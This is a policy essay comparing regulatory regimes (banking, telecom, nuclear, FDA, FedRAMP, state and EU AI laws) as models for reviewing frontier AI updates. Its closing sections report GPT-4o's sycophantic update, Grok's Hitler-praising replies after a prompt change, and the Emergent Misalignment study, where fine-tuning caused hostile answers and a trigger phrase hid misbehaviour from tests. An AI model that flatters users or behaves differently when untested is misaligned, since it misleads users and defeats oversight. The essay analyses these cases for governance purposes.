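The idea spread quickly in the summer of 2026. In June Google published a framework that used FINRA's structure, according to Thomas. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the process was shown to work, they would have to take part in order to release a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body working by the end of the year.

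Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The plan followed complaints from developers about the government's improvised restrictions on new models. The regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal. It was unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

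The plan then stalled. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft order that called for a self-regulatory organization (SRO). *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also reported on 28 August that progress had stopped. By early September the White House was considering either a FINRA-style body or a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had raised concerns about a national regulator in a call with President Trump in mid-August. The timing suggests the call may have stopped the order, but does not show that it did.

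On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, Senate majority leader John Thune said that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Steele (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the history of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us*. He thinks self-regulatory organizations can play only a narrow role in finance, alongside public oversight.

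The administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump said that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text was not yet public, and *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that enforcement was uncertain.

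Thomas would build his supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's unit for testing frontier models. In November a further problem emerged for plans like this, which rely on existing staff. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center's staff, now apparently working under a new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

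According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the White House announced on 4 December that AI companies would establish minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models. The agreement includes the industry standards and outside checks that supporters of a self-regulatory organization want. But it is not a statute, so it cannot compel a developer to join or give the standards the force of law. The companies can probably revise their standards as quickly as they like, including to weaken them.

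## What happened when telephone services and banks changed quickly

Utility and bank regulators have sometimes had to deal with fast change, contrary to an assumption behind the case against borrowing from their regimes. Computing began to spread across American telephone lines in the 1960s, and Silicon Valley Bank quadrupled in size in a few years before it failed in March 2023. The regimes coped badly in both cases, because the telephone regulator made companies wait too long and the bank's supervisors were slow to act.

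### Separating telephone lines from data services

In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, began to study whether and how to regulate computer services sold over telephone lines. If the FCC left AT&T alone, the company, which owned most of the network, might overcharge telephone customers and use the money to undercut rivals in computing. But regulating every computer service like a telephone call would mean that each needed an approved tariff. The FCC addressed this problem in a series of proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries.

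In its second Computer Inquiry, decided in 1980, the FCC distinguished two kinds of service. A "basic" service carries the customer's information from one place to another, and it stayed under tariff. An "enhanced" service uses the network to do something more, such as storing a voice message. The FCC decided that the part of the Communications Act governing telephone companies' prices and terms did not apply to enhanced services, so a new data company could launch a service, or change it every week, without asking for approval. AT&T had to keep its own enhanced services in a separate business.

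The FCC later concluded that the drawbacks of this separation outweighed its benefits. In the third inquiry, the FCC (1986) let telephone companies combine the two kinds of service if they gave rivals access to the network equivalent to what their own services received, disclosed technical information about it, and followed rules on accounting and the use of customers' data. The Bell companies, which had taken over AT&T's local networks when a court broke up the company, also needed FCC approval for their plans to connect rivals.

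The FCC's *Computer III Further Remand Proceedings* (1999) stopped requiring the Bell companies to get their plans approved in advance, but kept the access rules in simpler form. The web had transformed data services by then, so the fact that the rules lasted supports the argument that a regulator can enforce equal access to AI models without predicting what the models will do.

The FCC had a clear boundary because carrying a signal is a fairly stable activity, whatever the signal contains. The boundary between AI models and applications is much less stable.

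### What delay cost telephone customers

The boundary also did harm. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer voice messaging as part of its ordinary network. It told the FCC that a separate system would take three years to introduce and cost substantially more. The FCC refused because separation was technically possible. It expected other companies to supply the service, but they never offered it to households and small businesses. A few months later, the court judgment that broke up AT&T barred the Bell companies from offering such services too. The FCC changed its mind in 1986 and the court in 1988, and customers got voice messaging in 1990.

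In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the economist Jerry Hausman estimated what customers had lost. His method treats a service that nobody can buy as one whose price is too high for anyone to pay. He used sales and prices in 18 states from 1991 to 1994 to estimate how demand falls as the price rises, and worked out the price at which demand would reach zero. He used the gap between that price and the actual one to estimate how much customers gain from having the service.

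In the simplest version, demand falls in a straight line and the gain is the area of a triangle:

gain = ½ × number of customers × (price at which demand is zero − actual price)

Hausman estimated that demand for voice messaging would fall to zero at about $13 a month, while customers paid about $8. The average gain per customer is half the $5 difference, which comes to $480 million a year for 16 million customers. His preferred estimate is $1.27 billion a year. It assumes that demand shrinks as the price rises but never quite reaches zero, because a few people would pay a great deal. On either figure, several years of delay probably cost customers billions of dollars.

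Mobile telephones were a much larger case. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service did not begin until 1983 because the FCC could not decide whether to license AT&T, its competitors or both. Scandinavia and Japan started earlier, with equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented. Hausman used 1989 to 1993 data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas to estimate that mobile service was worth $31 billion to $50 billion a year to customers. He put the total cost of the seven to ten years of delay at close to $100 billion, while three other researchers had earlier estimated about $85 billion.

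These totals are rough because they rely on an assumption about demand at prices far above any ever charged. The highest estimate for mobile service has a standard error of $22.6 billion, nearly half the estimate itself. Ariel Pakes, an economist whose comment appeared with Hausman's paper, disliked much of the statistical method but found the lower figures convincing. He wrote that it was hard to imagine the keenest customer refusing to pay another $5 a month for voice messaging.

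Hausman also had to assume what mobile service would have cost in 1983, and he chose a price 50 percent higher than in 1994. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, replied that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so the assumed price may be far too low. He added that a decision in the mid-1970s would have given each market to a single company, whereas the FCC eventually licensed two competitors. Some of the delay may therefore have been useful.

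### Fewer services, and later ones

James Prieger, another economist, studied a wider range of services. The Bell companies needed approval to launch enhanced services, but for a time a court order set these rules aside. *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (Prieger, 2002) uses that interval as a natural experiment. Its model estimates how often companies create services and how long each service waits for approval. During the interval, the companies created 60 to 99 percent more services than the model predicts they would have under the stricter rules. Prieger concluded that they would have introduced 62 percent more services over the whole study period if the rules had not existed.

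In the newspaper article *Net neutrality policy and the future of your Internet*, Prieger gave the average regulatory delay as nine months. He put the loss from delaying voice mail at over $900 million, a little less than Hausman's main estimate for one year. He thought the more serious harm was that companies facing a wait might not release a service at all.

The interval is a weaker test than an experiment. Companies that expected the strict rules to return had a reason to hurry their launches, so they might have introduced some of the extra services later anyway. Counting services also gives a minor variation the same weight as voice mail. The count covers only the regulated companies, not the rivals the FCC was trying to protect.

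However, a second study supports the same conclusion. In *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, Prieger (2001) studied a telephone company in Indiana after the state released it from traditional profit regulation. The company created services at three times its previous rate, and expected approval delays nearly disappeared.

A nine-month wait would be very long for an AI developer. It would have kept Anthropic's first model of 2026 from customers until November, when Fable 5.2 was ready.

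The dollar figures are harder to apply to AI models. The losses Hausman estimated are large because customers could not buy the service at any price. If a regulator holds back a new Claude model for a month, customers still have the previous one and lose only the improvement. Delaying the first model that can do some valuable job would be closer to the mobile telephone case.

The telephone studies also offer little evidence about safety. The FCC feared unfair competition, and Hausman estimated that the economic loss from cross-subsidies would have been under $100,000, against a gain of more than $1 billion. Rosston replied that cross-subsidies can also move a lot of money from customers to companies. Delaying a dangerous AI model, such as one that could help start an epidemic, could prevent harm larger than anything in these studies, and neither economist was trying to estimate harm of that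 kind.

### Regulated prices when costs are falling

Hausman also objected to a 1996 FCC order that made local telephone companies rent parts of their networks to competitors at prices based on current costs. A company that had bought switching equipment for about $200 a line in the late 1980s would have to charge as if it had paid the later price of $70. A competitor could also wait to see which new services succeeded and rent those at cost, while the company that had taken the risk paid for all the failures.

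Hausman had testified for the local companies in that proceeding. Rosston answered that the FCC's rules let state regulators allow for uncertainty and for investments a company cannot recover. Pakes thought the rules would probably discourage innovation, but called Hausman's analysis seriously incomplete. The dispute matters for AI because an equal-access duty could require a developer to sell to everyone either at its own published price or at a regulator's estimate of cost. A developer that sets its own price still earns a return on a successful model. It may not earn one at the regulator's estimate, which falling computing costs would make especially hard to get right.

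### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank was the 16th largest bank in the United States at the end of 2022. Its business depended on start-ups and technology companies, and 94 percent of its deposits had no government insurance, compared with about 45 percent across the industry. It had invested much of this money in long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because newer bonds pay more. The rules let the bank leave those losses out of its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds. Its equity at the end of 2022 was $15 billion on its books but minus $3 billion at market prices.

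The events below come from Tarullo, who draws on the Federal Reserve's 2023 review and on the supervisory records it released.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The bank passes $100 billion in assets |
| July 2022 | A stricter rule for larger banks starts to apply, requiring enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of stress; the bank falls short |
| During 2022 | The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 0.75 points at each of four meetings; customers steadily withdraw deposits |
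| December 2022 | The bank passes the threshold for a further, standardised liquidity rule |
| 8 March 2023 | It announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and tries to raise capital |
| 9 March | Customers withdraw over $40 billion |
| 10 March | The bank expects to lose another $100 billion that day; regulators close it |

The final run took two days, too fast for any examination. But the losses had been building for about a year, so the supervisors had months to act.

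The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks after the failure. It blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, and it also found two faults in its own supervision. Supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and they did not do enough about the weaknesses they found.

### What the supervisors missed

The supervisors concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash and paid too little attention to how much cash it could raise. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the growth in government-backed bonds had apparently reassured them. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but the bank might still have to sell them at a loss. The released records also contain no sign that supervisors saw the danger of having so many large depositors in one industry.

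The bank's growth made this worse. The inspector general noted that the staff assigned to the bank when it was a smaller regional lender lacked expertise. The rules also lagged. The bank passed $100 billion in 2021, but the new liquidity requirement did not apply until July 2022, when rising interest rates were already reducing the value of its bonds.

Secrecy explains little of the failure. Bank analysts knew about the bonds and their unrecorded losses, and large investors learned of them through the analysts. The supervisors had better access to information than the analysts but still underestimated the problem.

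### What they found and did not stop

When the bank fell short of the new liquidity rule in July 2022, supervisors may have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was "operational", not "real". They took no action, and the bank failed eight months later. A model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had also indicated a possible liquidity concern, but nobody followed up.

The strongest warning came from the bank's own models, which produced unfavourable results for liquidity and interest-rate risk. Managers responded by changing the models' assumptions instead of the bank's business. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign, yet supervisors did not take quick and tough action. They were also slow to send formal findings and to lower the bank's ratings. It is unclear from the public record how much of the delay was due to the examiners' patience and how much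 to slow review by their superiors.

The Federal Reserve's review also blamed policy. According to KQED, it concluded that rule changes in 2019 and a less assertive culture among supervisors had let the problems worsen. The cultural part is hard to prove. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's most interesting conclusions "also the most nebulous". The review conceded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objected that the Federal Reserve had blamed deregulation but not inflation or its own interest-rate increases.

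### Why Tarullo expects more failures

Tarullo, writing in July 2026, thinks bank supervision will keep failing from time to time, even under officials who believe in it, mainly because of how supervisors work inside their own agencies. Senior officials cannot watch what each examiner does, so they set priorities, and over the years these become a checklist. Examiners who work through the list have done what the agency asked, but one who spends a month on an unlisted danger may neglect a listed one and may then see superiors reject the concern. If the bank hears of the rejection, it may start to ignore that examiner.

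The examiner could also get the blame if the bank failed. But supervisors told Tarullo, in conversations he admits were unscientific, that a failure usually seems unlikely and distant, while displeasing the agency has immediate consequences. The checklist therefore works for dangers that someone senior has already thought of but works badly for new ones, which are a large part of why examiners have discretion.

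Outside pressure on bank examiners mostly favours leniency. A bank that thinks its examiner is too strict can complain to the agency or to Congress, but the public cannot see when an examiner is too lax. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties protested that it would hurt growth. Over 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many of them with heavy losses on such loans.

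Supervisors are also short of people and skills. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022.

The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision outlined a series of improvements in a letter published with the 2023 review, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023). Tarullo was disheartened by how closely the 2023 criticisms resembled those the Federal Reserve had made of itself after the 2008 crisis. He thinks AI may be the best hope for a larger change. A government model could search confidential and public data for unusual risks, and supervisors would have to report how they had dealt with each one. The search could catch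 a danger missing from the checklist, and the reports would leave a record if nobody acted. He accepts that this is speculation.

### Less attention to procedure

The 2023 review called for stronger supervision, but American regulators have loosened supervision since 2025. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve was planning to cut its supervisory staff by 30 percent. In November it changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient", provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. Since April 2026, its examiners have needed specific approval for each review that compares several banks. The agencies have also closed older findings and narrowed the definition of an unsafe practice, which gives examiners fewer grounds to intervene early.

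The officials responsible think supervisors had been looking at the wrong things. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said in June 2025 that focusing on material financial harm was meant to reduce attention to "processes" and "documentation". The Silicon Valley Bank case supports this view, because supervisors studied procedures while the bank's finances deteriorated. Tarullo agrees that supervisors sometimes issue findings on minor matters or insist on one favoured procedure when another works as well.

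He nevertheless calls the new policy "badly misguided". Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital was well above the minimum, so a test based on capital would have missed the danger. Several warning signs were procedural. Managers had altered the models' assumptions, and the bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Supervisors need to look at both procedures and finances, and the new policy makes it harder to look at procedures. Its effects may not be visible until the next financial shock.

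### Examiners inside AI companies

Supporters of bank-style supervision for AI emphasize access to internal information. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had that access, so a plan for AI also needs to specify who must act on a finding and by when. After the 2023 failures, the Government Accountability Office suggested something similar for banks. Tarullo describes a procedure with named officials and deadlines for considering an examiner's request to escalate a concern. He expects it to help only slightly, because the examiner must still be willing to make the request. Deadlines would probably matter more for AI, since a developer could replace the model while the agency considered the request. In the Unicorn AI story, the company has seven days to answer a findings letter, but the supervisor has no deadline for sending one.

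The liquidity rule's late arrival also suggests that regulatory thresholds can take effect too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger counts planned as well as past research spending, so it should apply to a fast-growing company sooner than one based only on past spending. Finding examiners who understand that company could still take longer.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure differs from the risks of AI in two important ways. The bank's losses could be calculated from public bond prices, but no similar calculation gives the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital. Supervisors missed the danger at the bank even though it was measurable, so they may do worse with AI. Money can also repair much of the damage from a bank failure. The government guaranteed the uninsured deposits and lent to other banks on generous terms, which ended the panic, although two more large banks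 failed. It could not reverse an epidemic started with a model's help, so acting late would do far more harm.

The case also gives a one-sided picture of supervision. The public usually sees examiners' work only after a bank has failed, when decisions that seemed reasonable at the time look foolish. If an examiner persuades a bank to fix a dangerous weakness, outsiders probably never hear of it. Studies of large numbers of banks suggest on the whole that supervision has made banking safer, according to Tarullo, though they ask different questions and do not all agree. Most of the researchers are affiliated with the banking agencies, which control the confidential data.

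## Which model updates should trigger a review

A regulator that reviewed only the updates that might do serious harm could spare AI developers most of the delay that telephone companies suffered. But if nobody can identify those updates before release, the regulator must either require approval for every change, even an edit to a system prompt, or let some dangerous changes through. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and cloud computing have faced similar difficulties. Each has adopted a form of change control, a procedure for sorting changes by risk into those that need approval, those that need notice and those that need only a record.

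### Changes to a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant's licence is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it might suffer and the calculations showing that its safety systems could handle them. Over the following decades, the operator replaces pumps and rewrites procedures. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, allows it to make many of these changes without first getting approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

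The rule's text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers modifications that affect a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. The operator must get a licence amendment first if the change alters the technical specifications in the licence, or if it would do any of these things:

1. cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident the report has evaluated
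2. cause such an increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
3. cause such an increase in the consequences of an evaluated accident
4. cause such an increase in the consequences of a malfunction
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report
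7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis

If the operator decides that none of these applies, it can go ahead without an amendment. It must record its reasons, keep the record of a change to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. An inspector can later check the operator's reasoning.

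"Minimal" is not much use without a number. For the consequences of an accident, NRC staff and the industry settled on 10 percent of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit, with a separate guideline value as a further cap. If the limit were 25 units of radiation and the calculated dose were 5, a change could raise the dose by at most 2 units. Advisers to the NRC complained in 1999 that nobody had properly justified the 10 percent figure. If the operator recalculates the gap each time, ten successive changes could also use up about 65 percent of the original gap, unless they reached the cap first. Since June 2026 the NRC has also accepted an alternative to the eight criteria that draws on newer risk information, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

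The first four criteria would be hard to apply to a frontier model because they depend on whether a risk has increased, and there is no agreed baseline. The fifth needs no baseline, but almost any new ability creates the possibility of a new type of accident, so a strict regulator would require approval for nearly every update. The eighth would carry over well because it would stop a developer from switching to an easier safety test without permission. Silicon Valley Bank's managers did roughly that when they changed their models' assumptions.

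### Plans approved in advance for medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A company might therefore have to apply again each time it retrains its software on new scans. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again.

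FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the changes, which should be few, specific and testable. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, and sets the pass marks in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a change fails its tests and the company cannot fix the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

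The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose a company allows each update to lower accuracy by one percentage point. Ten updates could each pass a comparison with the last version while lowering accuracy by ten points in total, which a comparison with the original would reveal.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, retrained it under a plan the FDA had approved with the original product. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in people who did not have it, and to do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

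Few companies use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices, but in both a large majority had no plan. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why so few companies use the plans. Many companies may have had few updates to plan for, since most medical AI stays locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*.

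The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not allow new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. This restriction is the main obstacle to applying the method to frontier models. Fibresolve has a single use, and doctors can eventually find out whether it was right, but a general-purpose assistant has no comparable list of uses. The FDA thinks it would struggle to assess most changes to a device's stated uses in advance, which supports Stoica's complaint about certifying general-purpose systems.

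### Notices for cloud services

FedRAMP, the US government programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, has moved further from requiring approval. Cloud companies with a government customer used to need permission for significant changes, which encouraged them to build separate government versions. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that they could give notice instead.

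Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a company classifies each change to its service. A "routine recurring" change, such as an ordinary software patch, needs no notice. An "adaptive" change, such as a larger improvement that takes weeks to develop, needs notice within 10 business days after the company finishes it. For a "transformative" change, which alters the service's risks or customers' responsibilities, the company must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days before it starts and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It reports again after finishing the work and after verifying the result. A change that moves the whole service into another certification class needs a new assessment.

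In FedRAMP's examples for AI, adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. Adding an AI capability that uses those data in a different way is transformative, and so is training on them. These categories suit FedRAMP's purpose of protecting government data, but they depend little on how a model behaves. If a company had added Claude Opus 5.5 to an approved service on the model's launch day, 22 September, notice would have been due by 6 October. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 between those dates.

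FedRAMP also treats tuning a service's performance settings as routine. If OpenAI had deliberately cut the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems, it might not have had to give notice. But OpenAI cut the time by accident, so it would not have classified the change at all.

Two exceptions in FedRAMP's rules could be useful for AI. In an emergency, a company can make any change at once and send the paperwork later. FedRAMP can also impose its strictest treatment, prior approval of changes, on a company that is under a formal plan to correct its failings.

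There is little evidence yet on how well this works. FedRAMP's target was for most companies certified under its older process to adopt the notices by the end of 2026. The rules become compulsory on 1 January 2027, and those companies have a grace period until 1 June.

### What AI laws count as a modified model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not approval. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which under the law involves a single incident causing more than 50 deaths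 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". It must then follow that framework, and it cannot lawfully make materially misleading statements about doing so. A developer could still adopt a narrow definition and follow it. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to write a framework or publish a definition. The law also lacks the annual outside audits that SB 1047 would have required, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, so no auditor would routinely question a developer's classification.

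The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. It asks large developers to describe their approach "in detail" and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office in charge will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office might be able to define a substantial modification under the act's section on rule-making authority.

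The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat the original developer and later modifiers differently. Everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties continue through every update. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

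The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to a trigger based on risk. A developer that signs it agrees to update its safety report when it has reason to think a change has "materially undermined" the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer can all do this. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before release. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code covers more kinds of update than the American laws do, but the developer is still the first to decide whether its own safety argument has failed.

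The EU has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical products. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment unless the company defined the change during the first one. This exception resembles the FDA's plans, but the law doesn't make clear how much detail the company must give, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### Why training compute is a poor trigger

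Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk" and needs stricter treatment. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why such thresholds appealed to legislators. When larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, regulators could roughly forecast a model's abilities from the computing power and data that went into its pretraining. Only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs, so regulators could also leave everyone else alone.

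A model can also improve by reasoning for longer, as OpenAI's o1 showed. A developer could therefore double a model's reasoning time and make it better at finding security flaws without adding to the training compute that counts toward a threshold.

California and New York count later training toward their compute thresholds, including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the laws cover the model, although pretraining alone would not have passed the 10²⁶ threshold. If pretraining took only 4 × 10²⁵, the same reinforcement learning would bring the total to 7 × 10²⁵, and the laws would not cover this second model even if it were better at hacking than the first.

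A cumulative total is even less useful for deciding which updates to review. Once a model passes 10²⁶, every later version passes it too, whether the update changes the model's tone or teaches it to run a laboratory. A trigger based on a company's spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would share this problem because it determines which companies are covered without distinguishing between their updates.

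*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to replace both the measure a threshold uses and the number it sets. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

### Four updates under the rules

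Suppose a developer sells an assistant to the public and to federal agencies, and its current model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer plans four updates: replacing the model with a newly pretrained one, training the current model further on users' ratings, adding a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to match each user's tone, and giving the assistant a tool for controlling a web browser. The nuclear and medical columns below involve some guesswork because they treat the assistant as if it were a power plant or a medical device.

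| Update | Nuclear rule | FDA change plan | FedRAMP | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Approved first | Approved first | Notified afterwards, if added to an approved AI service | Published by release | Assessed and reported by release |
| Further training | Recorded if the added risk is minimal; otherwise approved first | Recorded if the plan covers it and it passes; otherwise probably approved first | Often notified afterwards; notified in advance if it uses federal data | Published only if the developer calls it substantial | Assessed before release if it undermines the safety argument |
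| System prompt edit | Recorded if the safety report describes the prompt; otherwise missed | Recorded, unless it could significantly affect safety | Probably missed, as routine | Missed | Probably missed |
| New tool | Approved first if it could cause a new type of accident | Approved first if it changes the intended use | Notified in advance if it uses federal data in a new way; otherwise usually notified afterwards | Probably missed | Assessed before release if it undermines the safety argument |

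The rules in all five columns cover the new model, though only those in the first two would let a regulator stop it. The prompt edit is the hardest to cover, because most of the rules were written for changes to a model or to the security of a service. The American AI laws differ most from the others on the new tool. Adding a browser tool doesn't change the weights, so a developer could reasonably say it had not modified the model.

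### Two updates that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o by training it further. Users soon found the model absurdly flattering, and it praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI later wrote that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together the changes had probably weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

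OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later called the release the wrong decision.

None of the rules above would clearly have stopped the update. Under a nuclear-style rule, OpenAI would probably have written an evaluation concluding that the risk had barely changed. An FDA-style plan would have helped only if it had included a test for flattery, because the update passed OpenAI's existing tests. SB 53 was not yet in force, and outside estimates put GPT-4o's training below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if the law had covered GPT-4o, the required report would have focused on catastrophic risks. The EU code lists harmful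 manipulation among its risks, so an assessor might have looked for something like flattery, but the code did not exist yet.

A human reviewer with power to delay the release might have done better, since the testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had. But the reviewer would have had to overrule good test scores because of that unease, and reviewers who did this often would also delay many harmless updates.

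OpenAI's fix is an argument against requiring approval for every change. The company first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. If it had had to wait for permission to edit the prompt, the faulty model would have stayed in use for longer. An emergency exception like FedRAMP's would avoid this delay.

The second case involved no new training. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to praise Hitler in public replies on the social network X. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, which had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours, including some to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

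A test of the weights alone would have missed this fault, as it would have missed GPT-5.2's shortened reasoning time. A rule that exempts prompt edits as routine would also have missed it, although this edit had a worse effect than many retrained models. But developers edit prompts too often for a regulator to approve each edit, and the edits are usually harmless. Automatic tests on a sample of hostile posts would have been more practical and might have revealed the problem within minutes.

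### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one task can also change how it behaves on others, which makes it harder for developers to sort updates by whether they need review. For *Emergent Misalignment*, released in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for computer code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans.

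The new model gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers picked questions that suited the experiment, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would see this behaviour. But the comparison shows that the training caused the change.

The researchers also kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. This result matters more for review, because a reviewer who looked only at the code in the two sets of examples could not have told which would produce the hostile model. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the question contained a particular phrase, and tests without the phrase found almost no misbehaviour.

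A compute trigger would not come close to catching such an update. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training like this:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

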